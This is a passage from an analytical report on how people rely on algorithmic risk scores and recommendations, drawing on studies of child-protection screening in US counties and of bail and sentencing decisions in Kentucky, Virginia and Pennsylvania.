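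If the researchers also know the right answer, they can separate good switches from bad ones. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define four outcomes for cases in which either the person's first answer or the advice is right, but not both.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the advice |
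| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

They then calculate two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the top two rows in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the bottom two rows in which the person kept the right answer. Someone who always ended with the right answer would score 100 percent on both.

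Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time. Without explanations of the advice, people switched to correct advice 30 percent of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept their own answer against wrong advice 72 percent of the time (relative self-reliance). The researchers read the 72 percent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people switched to wrong advice 28 percent of the time, almost as often as to correct advice, so it seems more likely that they disliked changing their answers and could hardly tell good advice from bad. When the software highlighted the words behind its prediction, people switched to wrong advice 31 percent of the time and to correct advice 39 percent of the time, a slightly more encouraging gap.

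Ten of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) used an older definition of over-reliance, which ignores the first answer and counts any wrong final answer that follows wrong advice. If advice is wrong in 100 cases, people may have already made the same mistake in 40 of them and switch to the wrong answer in 12 of the other 60. The older definition then gives 52 cases of over-reliance, while Schemmer's gives 12. The narrower count is better evidence of influence because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) points out, nobody can tell whether a person relied on advice that matched their first answer.

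Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, so they provide little direct evidence about experienced officials. Like the weight of advice, these measures require the official's answer before seeing the recommendation, which offices rarely record. Offices also often can't tell which decisions were right, because some outcomes never become visible.

### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases?

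Even a sensible person will sometimes over-rely by these definitions. Someone who follows advice that is right 90 percent of the time will sometimes follow wrong advice, and may have no way of knowing when. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's own answer and the advice, and knows how likely each answer is to be right. People over-rely if, when the advice contradicts their own answer, they follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would.

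This makes it possible to separate two causes of mistakes. Suppose a worker and a system disagree about 100 yes-or-no questions. The system is right in 45 of the 50 cases with long records but only 15 of the 50 with short records, so the worker is right in the other 35 short-record cases. The ideal decision-maker follows the system on long records and the worker on short ones, and gets 45 + 35 = 80 right.

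Ana also follows the system in 50 of the 100 cases, but picks them haphazardly and gets only about 50 right. She follows it the ideal number of times, so all 30 lost answers are what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell when the system is more likely to be right. Ben follows it in only 20 cases, all with long records, and gets about 56 right. He chooses his cases as well as anyone could, so his 24 lost answers are reliance loss, which comes from following the system too rarely. A manager who urged both to trust the system more would help Ben but miss Ana's problem. Both would have done better by following the system every time, which gives 60 right answers.

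When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that used questions from a law school admission test, they found that people had followed the advice somewhat too often but lost little by doing so. Most of the loss came from following the advice in the wrong cases.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Beyond AI advice* using signal detection theory, a framework for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. They analysed more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrest. When the advice contradicted people's own judgement, they accepted it 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent if it was wrong.

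Two formulas turn these rates into separate measures, where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve:

discrimination ability (d′) = z(right advice accepted) − z(wrong advice accepted)

response bias (c) = −½ × [z(right advice accepted) + z(wrong advice accepted)]

The average rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. A d′ of zero would mean that people accepted right and wrong advice equally often, while accepting 84 percent of right advice and 16 percent of wrong advice would give a d′ of about 2. A positive c means that people tended to reject advice. People were therefore poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to accept either. Averaged over the ten datasets, they got about 52 percent of the disagreements right, but would have got about 62 percent right by always accepting the advice.

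The agreement rate alone would not have shown any of this. Roughly three-quarters of the final answers matched the advice, but about two-thirds would have matched without it.

### Faults in override logs

Most agencies have a log of overrides but no experiment, and the log misses some departures. In 2019, Allegheny County staff received no recommendation for 72 percent of referrals, so they had nothing to override even if they ignored the score. A yes-or-no log can also miss partial departures. For example, a Dane County judge who accepts a recommended signature bond can add drug testing or monitoring. Ben-Michael and colleagues exclude such conditions when they count agreement.

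Staff can also change what goes into the software until it recommends what they want. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes this at a US agency where caseworkers fill in an assessment called CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths). An algorithm uses the answers to recommend services, choose a level of foster care and set the payment to foster parents. One child became severely ill around the holidays each year, and staff raised the scores beforehand because the form covered only the previous 30 days. Other caseworkers exaggerated a child's needs to get a higher payment and keep a good foster home, and newcomers learned from experienced colleagues how to do this unnoticed. The final decision matches the recommendation in each case, so the log shows agreement even though staff had overruled the system.

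A match may also come from an official who uses the score for their own purposes. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to handle competing pressures. If a judge has already decided and then cites a score that supports the decision, the log shows the same match as it would if the score had persuaded the judge.

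Even a complete and accurate log can mislead if it pools different kinds of recommendations. Dane County judges who had the printout departed from 48 percent of recommendations for cash bail but only 11 percent of those for a signature bond. The overall rate of 24.5 percent hides this difference, and it would change if the mix of recommendations changed. Cash bail made up about 35 percent of the recommendations. If a new formula cut this to 10 percent, the overall rate would fall to about 15 percent even if judges treated each kind of recommendation exactly as before. An agency that saw only the overall rate could easily conclude that its judges had come to trust the software.

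## How do child-protection screeners use risk scores?

Researchers have studied child-protection staff in several US counties, using case records, recorded meetings and randomised trials. In most of these counties, the score seems to have changed only a small share of decisions. Staff noticed very high scores but paid little attention to middling ones. When a score contradicted their view of a family, they usually kept their view.

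### New and experienced screeners

In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) compared screeners who were already doing the job when Allegheny County introduced its tool in 2016 with newer screeners who have always had a score. They wanted to see whose decisions followed the score more closely. Their data cover 28,736 referrals that 76 screeners handled between December 2016 and December 2019. For each referral, staff could choose whether to investigate.

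Eleven senior screeners had each handled at least 300 referrals before the tool arrived and at least 300 afterwards. Sixteen junior screeners had started later and each handled at least 300. The researchers classed the other 49 as temporary staff, who handled a quarter of the referrals.

Senior screeners investigated more often than other screeners at almost every score, but their decisions depended less on the score. Among otherwise similar referrals, each extra point on the score was associated with an increase of about 0.8 percentage points in a senior screener's chance of investigating, and about 1.1 in a junior screener's. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, the difference is roughly 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior ones.

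Inexperience alone can't explain the pattern, because the temporary staff followed the score no more closely than the senior screeners did. People who learned the job without a score may still rely on it less, and perhaps the temporary staff used the tool too rarely to get into the habit.

Nobody knows what the junior screeners would have decided without a score, because they never worked without one. They may simply judge families by the same records that the model uses. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced screeners, and some of that complexity may not appear in the data.

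Staff often departed from even the strongest prompt. Up to July 2018, they investigated only 63 percent of the 1,494 referrals whose displayed score triggered what the county then called a "mandatory" investigation. Supervisors had to approve the exceptions, and the screener's experience made no clear difference to how often supervisors approved them.

### What teams say when the score appears

Recorded meetings can show more directly whether a score changes anyone's mind. In Douglas County, Colorado, small teams of caseworkers discuss each report and decide whether to investigate it. Wildeman and colleagues transcribed 41 of these meetings, covering 207 reports, soon after the county introduced a risk score.

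The county randomly chose which teams could open the score and told those teams to reach a view before looking at it, so the transcripts show what staff thought beforehand.

The teams spent about 12 minutes on a typical report. They went through the family's history, read the new allegations and talked them over. Teams with access then opened the score, which, like Allegheny County's, runs from 1 to 20 and predicts removal from home within two years. The model uses 460 items from past records and nothing from the new report.

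When the score matched the team's view, someone usually remarked on it and the team moved on. Wildeman and colleagues found no case in which staff criticised a score they agreed with.

Middling scores frustrated staff. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another called such scores "useless". The complaint was partly fair, because a middling score mostly means that the family resembles other reported families. But in the transcripts, staff discussed only the score, although the screen also showed the predicted removal rate at each score, which could have helped them interpret it. That rate was below 5 percent for scores under 9 and reached 35 percent at a score of 20, so a child with a 12 was much more likely to stay at home than to be removed.

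A high score changed the decision only twice. In one case, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker reconsidered the child's cuts, which might have come from scratching, though nobody could rule out abuse. In the other, the team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 made one member uncomfortable with this, and the team asked the colleagues handling the open referral to also look into the new concerns.

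Only some of the 207 reports went to teams that could see a score, so the true rate of switching was higher than the 1 percent implied by these two changes, though the researchers still considered it low. The teams also knew that researchers were recording them, which could have made them more careful to look at the score or keener to show that they could think for themselves.

Wildeman and colleagues also tested whether teams investigated high-scoring reports more often than low-scoring ones, and found no significant association (p = 0.72). They took this as confirmation that scores rarely changed decisions. The test is weak because decisions can match scores that nobody has seen, and a sample of this size could easily miss a modest association. More surprisingly, the result implies that the teams and the model may have ranked families quite differently.

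### Two randomised trials

The recordings came from a wider randomised trial in Douglas County, which Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman published in 2025. Comparing teams with and without the score is a much better test of its influence. Wildeman and colleagues later reported that the effects were unexpectedly modest. Teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, but no less likely to screen out low-risk ones.

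In the transcripts, too, staff changed their minds twice, both times in favour of investigating. They may worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly. If so, a score that gives equal weight to warnings and reassurances will mainly add investigations, because staff will act more on the warnings.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a newer trial that found a clearer response to risk scores. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. Giving supervisors the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk, but changed little for the others.

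Supervisors in this trial handled investigations, whereas the Douglas County teams decided whether to start one. The supervisors may have had more power to act on a warning. But if they act on the score, it may partly cause the placements it predicts. Allegheny County largely avoids this problem by hiding its score from investigators.

Baron and colleagues also report fewer later referrals for maltreatment when supervisors had the score. This may mean children were safer, although a child in foster care also spends less time in the home that prompted the first report.

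### Scores in the morning but not in the afternoon

Because of a fault in the case-management system, screening teams in a large county in the western United States could see risk scores in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used this fault to estimate the scores' effect. Their data covered October 2020 to September 2023 and contained about 130,000 observations, each of one child on one report. The county introduced the tool in December 2021.

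The researchers conclude that the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports but had no such effect on higher-risk ones, and that its influence weakened over time. In their fullest model, using the score was associated with a drop of about 9 percentage points in the investigation rate for low- and medium-risk reports. But staff could choose whether to use the score, so the reports they used it for may have differed from the rest.

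Another of their models avoids this problem by using only whether the score was available. It estimates a fall of about 4 points for low-risk reports and a rise of about 5 points for reports in the second-highest risk category. The rise is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that only low-risk decisions changed.

A more basic weakness of the design is that the morning and afternoon teams may not have been comparable. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was 11 in both sessions. If the score discouraged investigations, the morning rate should have been lower. Morning teams may have been stricter from the start, or may have received more worrying reports, since the sessions differed in who made the reports and what they alleged.

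Comparing mornings with afternoons before the tool existed would check this, but Haim and Vaithianathan couldn't do so properly because the records did not reliably show when the earlier meetings took place. In their abstract, they describe a difference-in-differences design, which would compare the change in the mornings with the change in the afternoons, but in their discussion of limitations they write that the unreliable times made it impossible. The regressions also use only 6,845 to 22,804 observations, far fewer than the headline number. The study is therefore better evidence that any effect was small than that it was confined to low-risk reports.

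It is also unclear why the effect faded. Staff consulted the score more often over time, so they hadn't stopped looking at it. The researchers suggest that staff had either learned from the score or learned to ignore it. If they had learned from it, they would have applied what they learned in the afternoons too, and the gap between sessions would have closed even though the tool still affected decisions. Haim and Vaithianathan doubt that this happened much, because staff joined screening teams only a few times a month.

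The display gave each score a colour, from green to red, without recommending a decision. Teams were more likely to investigate children whose predicted risk was just high enough to turn the display from orange to red. This fits the Douglas County teams' interest in extreme scores. Two of the other three colour boundaries had no clear effect, and at the lowest, investigations fell as the risk category rose, so chance may explain some of the pattern.

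### Do scores widen or narrow racial gaps?

Black children are more likely than White children to come into contact with child-protection agencies, and a score built from their records could reproduce that difference. Two studies of Allegheny County seem to disagree about whether this happened. One found that staff reduced a racial gap that the tool would have produced. The other found that staff had produced a racial gap and the tool made it smaller.

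The first result comes from a 2022 paper by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues. The county then told them about errors in their data and sent a new dataset. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with the new data. The table shows the corrected shares of children in each group whom staff investigated and whom the tool alone would have selected.

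| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Stapleton and colleagues compare the bottom two rows. Staff who had the tool produced a much smaller gap than a computer would have by investigating every child with a high score. The correction barely changed this finding. The original paper also found that the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it, but the new data reversed that order, so the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.

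Rittenhouse and colleagues examine what changed when staff got the tool, comparing the situations in the top two rows. They used their own set of 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019 and counted referrals rather than children. Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among referrals with the same score and similar allegations, the gap was 6.4 points, and the tool reduced it by 3.1.

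Both findings can be true, because staff can use a tool without letting it decide. Suppose that 60 of 100 Black families and 40 of 100 White families have high scores. Without the tool, staff investigate 60 percent of the high-scoring Black families, 50 percent of the high-scoring White families and 40 percent of everyone else. They investigate 52 Black families and 44 White ones, a gap of 8.

If a default leads staff to investigate 65 percent of high-scoring families of each race, the totals become 55 and 50, and the gap falls to 5. Automatically investigating every high-scoring family and no others would have produced a gap of 20. The tool narrows the gap because it leads staff to treat families with the same score more alike, even though more Black families have high scores.

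Something like this probably happened in Allegheny County. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap shrank most among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, by 6 points, or 65 percent. Most of these referrals come with a default to investigate. The gap also varied less among screeners after the tool arrived, mainly because fewer screeners had very large gaps.

The before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that another change in 2016 affected Black and White families differently, although the researchers know of no such change in the county's procedures. The overall gap fell sharply in the year the tool was introduced and then partly rebounded, but the reduction lasted among the highest-scoring referrals. This again suggests that the default caused most of the reduction. Two of the three authors also helped to develop the tool.

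The gap in removals from home also narrowed. Referrals involving Black children had been 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months, and this difference fell by 1.9 points. As a check, Rittenhouse and colleagues compared these referrals with abuse reports that the county had to investigate regardless of the score. The estimated fall was similar, at 1.7 points, but it was significant only at the 10 percent level.

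The "tool alone" row describes a rule that the county never used and that would have selected 58 percent of all the children in the data. Selecting only children with "mandatory" scores would have led to investigations of 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of White children. That gap of 11.7 points is smaller than the 17.9-point gap but still wider than the staff's.

The row also describes the first version of the tool, which predicted removal and whether somebody would report the family again. According to a 2024 research summary from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the county later dropped the prediction about new reports because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. The gap could be wider or narrower in the current version.

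Staff may also have done less to narrow the racial gap than the table suggests. The "tool alone" row uses corrected scores, but a software fault had put wrong scores on many screens. Cheng and Chouldechova found that referrals about White children were more likely than those about Black children to show a score that was too high. The scores that staff saw therefore probably had a smaller racial gap than the corrected ones, even before staff used their judgement.

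In 2019, after the county had fixed the fault, staff were 5.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral about a Black child than one about a White child with the same score. The gap fell to less than 1 point once Cheng and Chouldechova controlled for the allegations, the children's ages and other recorded details. This is reassuring about screeners only if those details are fair. If teachers or doctors are quicker to report Black families, or describe them in more alarming terms, controlling for their reports will hide the difference.

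Studies in other places also found little evidence that scores widen racial gaps. *Better Together?* reports a field experiment in which access to the score narrowed the gap between Black and other children among those with low scores. But only about 4 percent of the children involved with that agency were Black, so the result may not apply to a county like Allegheny. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in Northampton County.

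Studies that cover many counties have found more mixed results. Haim and Vaithianathan summarise two, both of tools that staff use after an investigation has begun. Elizabeth Parker and colleagues (2022) found that predictive tools increased investigations of poorer families in some counties of one state, while disparities fell in others. Martin Eiermann (2024) studied 121 counties and found smaller gaps between racial groups, but possibly more intervention in the lives of poor children. A county that checks only for racial bias could miss an increase in intervention among poor families.

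Screening is also only one source of the racial gap. About 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's residents are Black. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' data, 49.8 percent of the referrals that staff could screen out involved a Black child, as did 55.2 percent of those they investigated. If staff had investigated these referrals at the same rate whether or not they involved a Black child, the share among investigated referrals would still have been 49.8 percent, so most of the gap arises before a referral reaches a screener.

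### Resistance or selective use?

Several caseworkers in Douglas County thought the score depended too much on a family's history. A family with a long history could get a high score even if the new allegation was minor, and a family with no history could get a low one even if a child was hurt. In one case, a child had been hurt in a fight with their mother, and the team was going to investigate regardless of the score. A caseworker guessed that without the family's earlier records, the score "would be a 1".

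Staff also said the score missed recent events, such as a divorce or a parent's decision to stop taking medication. It didn't show whether the person making the report was trustworthy, or who was currently looking after the child. One team thought a score was too high because it counted old allegations against a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight. In four cases, staff justified screening out a report by saying the family was already getting help or seeing a social worker.

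Much of this is correct, because the Douglas County model leaves out the new report and a caseworker who has just read it has information the model lacks. But some of the explanations were wrong. Staff expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the model did not use them. Some admitted they hadn't read the training material. Staff also looked for flaws only when they disagreed with the score, which is a poor way to find out how often it is wrong.

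Wildeman and colleagues conclude that staff used the tool selectively, giving weight to extreme scores and discounting the rest. They found no sign that staff resisted it on principle, and staff didn't treat it as a threat to their authority. Staff opened the score when the rules required it, made a game of guessing it and were pleased when it supported them.

A less flattering interpretation is that the team was complying with the procedure without using the score. It would decide first, open the score because it had to, and then explain away any disagreement. Two decisions did change, so this wasn't always the case, but two are too few to show that selective use was common. The order of the meeting may also have mattered, because the team had already agreed on an answer when the score appeared and had to reopen the discussion to change it.

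Staff may also depart from a score because it predicts something other than what they must decide. In the western county, state law requires teams to judge whether a child is at imminent risk of serious abuse or neglect, while the score predicts whether the child will leave home within two years. A team can believe the prediction and still conclude that the current report gives it no legal reason to investigate. Stapleton and colleagues similarly object to judging Allegheny County's workers against the outcome the tool predicts, because the workers are not trying to predict the same outcome.

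If staff are selective rather than resistant, they should follow a better score more closely. Cheng and Chouldechova's figures allow a rough check. Among referrals with similar recorded details, each extra point on the score was associated with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of an investigation up to July 2018, when the fault was still distorting scores. In 2019, after the county had fixed the fault and replaced the first model, the rise was about 1.9 percentage points. Staff may have come to trust the score more because it had improved, but a better score would also match more of the decisions they would have made anyway.

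## How do bail judges respond to risk scores and recommendations?

Since 1976, Kentucky's courts have used an algorithm to assess people awaiting trial, according to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025). Allegheny County introduced its screening tool forty years later.

After an arrest, a judge sets the conditions on which the person can go home before trial. The judge can accept a promise to return to court or require money bail, and anyone who can't pay stays in jail without having been convicted. Judges are supposed to choose the lowest bail that will bring the person back to court and keep the public safe. McKay describes a case in which police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested a man in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges, and the judge set bail at $7,500. He couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even a few days in jail can make someone lose a job, and people in jail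 are more likely to plead guilty.

Courts are a good place to study departures from recommendations. Bail judges decide within minutes and have a narrower legal aim than a child-protection team. State law often sets the date recommendations begin and the score at which they change. Court records cover many years, so researchers can check whether an effect lasts.

### A new default in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how Kentucky judges set bail. A pretrial officer, who is a court employee, interviews the arrested person, calculates a risk score and phones a judge within 24 hours. The judge decides during the call, without seeing the defendant.

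From March 2011 to June 2013, the officer added up points for 12 yes-or-no questions. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and the judge heard the level but not the score. A man with another case pending (7 points), a past failure to appear in court (2), a past misdemeanour conviction (2) and no verified local address (2) would score 13, which was moderate risk. If he also couldn't show a means of support, he would score 14, which was high risk.

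Until June 2011, officers and judges did not have to discuss a defendant's risk level. A new law then required them to discuss it and added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, with no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Release without money bail became the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but a judge could override it by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk".

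The legislature was asking judges for a big change. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, and judges had been granting release without money bail in only 31 percent of those. Albright calculates that recommending such release for scores below 4, rather than below 14, would have matched what judges already did. Judges were therefore likely to override the recommendation often, whatever they thought of the score.

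The law professor Megan Stevenson published the first study of the reform in 2018. In the reform's first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Judges "were going back to their prior ways", Stevenson told The Intercept (2020).

The effect on who got out of jail was even smaller. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 percent, when full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Within a couple of years, the rate was lower than before the reform. Many who benefited from the new default would probably have paid money bail and been released anyway, which would explain why overall release rose less than release without money bail.

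Kentucky replaced its scoring tool with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013, so the later figures show how judges responded to a different score.

Statewide averages also hide large differences between judges. The median Kentucky judge released 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but some released more than 70 percent and others almost none. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports that judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar White ones, and that racial disparities in release grew.

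### Sentencing in Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a later stage, when judges sentence people convicted of felonies. Virginia's legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and in 2002 the state began scoring people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. The score predicted whether they would be convicted of another felony within three years. If the score was below a cutoff, an official ticked a box on the front of the judge's worksheet marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative was probation or another sentence without custody, or a shorter stay in jail for people facing prison.

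The recommendation affected sentencing. People who scored just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Still, judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion. They could ignore the recommendation without extra work, because the ordinary sentence also complied with the state's guidelines and needed no written justification.

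Overall, the reform didn't reduce incarceration. In their 2018 brief, Stevenson and Doleac found that 34 percent of eligible offenders were diverted before the tool was introduced and 33 percent after. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the changes cancelled out, much as they did in Dane County. In the published version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), they also report no detectable gain in public safety.

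Many departures favored young defendants. Young people tend to have high risk scores because age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. It actually rose by 4 points. The judges may have believed the predictions but still thought young defendants deserved another chance.

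As in Kentucky, the tool's influence seemed to decline over time and varied from judge to judge. The strictest judges diverted around 20 percent of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70 percent. Some of the strict judges may have had few local alternatives to jail. Brandon Garrett and John Monahan also found that use of the tool varied widely in Virginia, and the judges surveyed in their article *Judging Risk* were divided about risk assessment.

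Judges did not initiate all of these departures. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the prosecution and defence often agree on a sentence that the judge only has to approve. Officials also did not fill in the risk worksheet for about 30 percent of the people who seemed eligible.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

Agencies usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell which one changes decisions. Kentucky introduced the score first and added the recommendation between March 2011 and June 2013, a period when officials did not change how they calculated the score. If recommendations affect judges only by telling them how risky someone is, this one should not have changed their decisions, because they could already hear the risk level.

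Albright tested this with about 131,000 initial bail decisions. After the law took effect, release without money bail ("lenient bail") rose by about 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk ones, an increase of about 50 percent from the earlier rate of 31 percent. The effect looks smaller when measured as a reduction in departures from the recommendation. Judges would otherwise have gone against it in 69 of every 100 cases, and they switched to following it in about 15 of those, or 22 percent. The equivalent figure for Dane County was 19 percent.

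Some of the increase could have come from judges who hadn't used the risk level before the law required them to. To exclude this effect, Albright looked at the two scores where the level changes. The table shows how much more likely lenient bail was just below each cutoff than just above it.

| Cutoff | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
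| Moderate to high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

At the upper cutoff, people with scores of 13 and 14 are much alike, but the judge hears "moderate" for one and "high" for the other. Before the law, the 6.5-point gap came from that label and from a difference in past felony convictions. After it, people with a 13 also had a recommendation for lenient bail. The extra 6.2 points measure the effect of that recommendation, if judges used the labels equally often in both periods.

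The lower cutoff gives a rough estimate of how often judges used the labels before the law. The label changes at that cutoff but the recommendation doesn't, so the gap should have stayed the same after the law if judges had always used the labels. It grew from 7.9 points to 9.9, which suggests that judges had used them in about 80 percent of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

The newly used labels could therefore explain part of the 6.2 points. A label's full effect at the upper cutoff could be at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 8.1 points. A fifth of that is 1.6 points, which leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation itself. Of people with a score of 14, 16 percent got lenient bail, so the recommendation made lenient bail 30 to 40 percent more likely in these marginal cases.

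This range is less certain than it looks because it is calculated as if the estimates in the table were exact. The "before" figures come from less than three months of data, and the 2.0-point change is not statistically significant. The range also depends on the assumption that judges used the labels equally often at both cutoffs.

Albright found further support for this result in misdemeanour cases where the defendant scored zero, with no past convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Any judge could see that these defendants were low risk, so the label should have given them almost no new information. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

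The 2011 law was about 150 pages long and made other changes too. For example, it required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, and Albright excluded those offences from the analysis. More importantly, the recommendation came from the state legislature, and judges might be less influenced by one from a software company or a court's own managers.

### Does a recommendation shield judges from blame?

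It is much easier to see when a bail judge was wrong to release someone than when the judge was wrong to jail them. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the judge may end up in the news. But nobody can know whether the man who spent 83 days in jail in Fayette County would have come back to court. Albright argues that a lenient recommendation shifts some of the blame for a mistaken release from the judge to whoever wrote the recommendation.

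A simple version of Albright's model shows how a recommendation could change a judge's decision. Suppose a defendant has a 20 percent chance of missing court or committing a crime if released, and the judge counts the resulting blame as a harm of 10. The expected harm of lenient bail is 0.2 × 10 = 2. Money bail carries a 50 percent chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, which the judge counts as a harm of 3. Its expected harm is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation cuts the harm of blame from 10 to 7 while the defendant's risk stays at 20 percent, the expected harm of lenient bail falls to 1.4, so the judge chooses it instead.

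The Kentucky results fit this model, but they also fit others. Judges may have thought they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier not to give a reason for an override. The recommendation could also have carried information. A judge who hears "moderate risk" doesn't know what chance of misconduct that means, and might conclude from the new law that it is fairly low. This explanation is less convincing for the misdemeanour cases with a score of zero. The evidence that recommendations matter in their own right is therefore stronger than the evidence that they matter because of blame.

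Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. In New York City, judges often remarked in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. The Milwaukee case suggests that a recommendation can also expose officials to blame if they are more lenient than recommended.

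Virginia had a separate tool for sex offenders, which could only raise the maximum recommended sentence. Sentences nevertheless became shorter on average after the tool was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score acted as a "political shield" for judges who wanted to be lenient. Several judges had told them that releasing the wrong person has worse consequences for a judge than jailing the wrong person. Sex offenders made up only 3 percent of their sample, so their explanation is tentative. If it is right, a low score can protect a judge even without an explicit recommendation to be lenient.

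If judges want to avoid blame, they should respond differently to recommendations when voters are paying attention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct changed little.

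This fits the idea that ignoring a warning is riskier for a judge when an election is near. But judges also tend to give harsher sentences as an election approaches, and a judge who became stricter would match more detention recommendations without paying more attention to the algorithm. The evidence would be stronger if judges also followed release recommendations more closely before an election. The blame argument predicts that they would, or at least that a lenient recommendation would reduce the pre-election increase in harshness.

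New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. In a 2018 brief, Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges' political incentives may have contributed, since governors who supported the reform appoint the state's judges. But New Jersey changed many parts of its bail system at once, so it is hard to know how much those incentives mattered.

### Judges who never look

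Some judges don't use the tool at all. In 2020, Pennsylvania's criminal courts were told to consult a new Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which estimates the chance of another conviction within three years of release. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". One judge did not know where the information was supposed to appear.

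After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed the most controversial parts of the tool, including the display of risk scores. The tool now only prompted judges to order "additional information" about low- and high-risk defendants, usually a background report by a probation officer. In Philadelphia and Allegheny counties, these reports mostly contained information judges could get by talking to the defendant. In some other counties, the reports already included a different risk assessment. A report could take 60 days, and one judge refused to keep someone in jail for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so".

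Most of the judges worried about racial bias or about overlooking the individual defendant, but Pruss found that these were secondary reasons for dismissing the tool. Even enthusiasts for risk assessment dismissed it, and most judges wanted more data at sentencing, such as which treatments work best for people who use drugs. Pruss therefore blames how the institutions designed and introduced the tool rather than a general distrust of algorithms.

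The interviews were few, and Pruss, who favours abolishing such tools, developed the questions with a campaign group. But the sentencing commission's own initial analysis also found that the tool had no effect. This kind of non-use is easy to misread in court data, because the record is the same whether a judge considered a prompt and rejected it or never saw it.

### How big are the effects overall?

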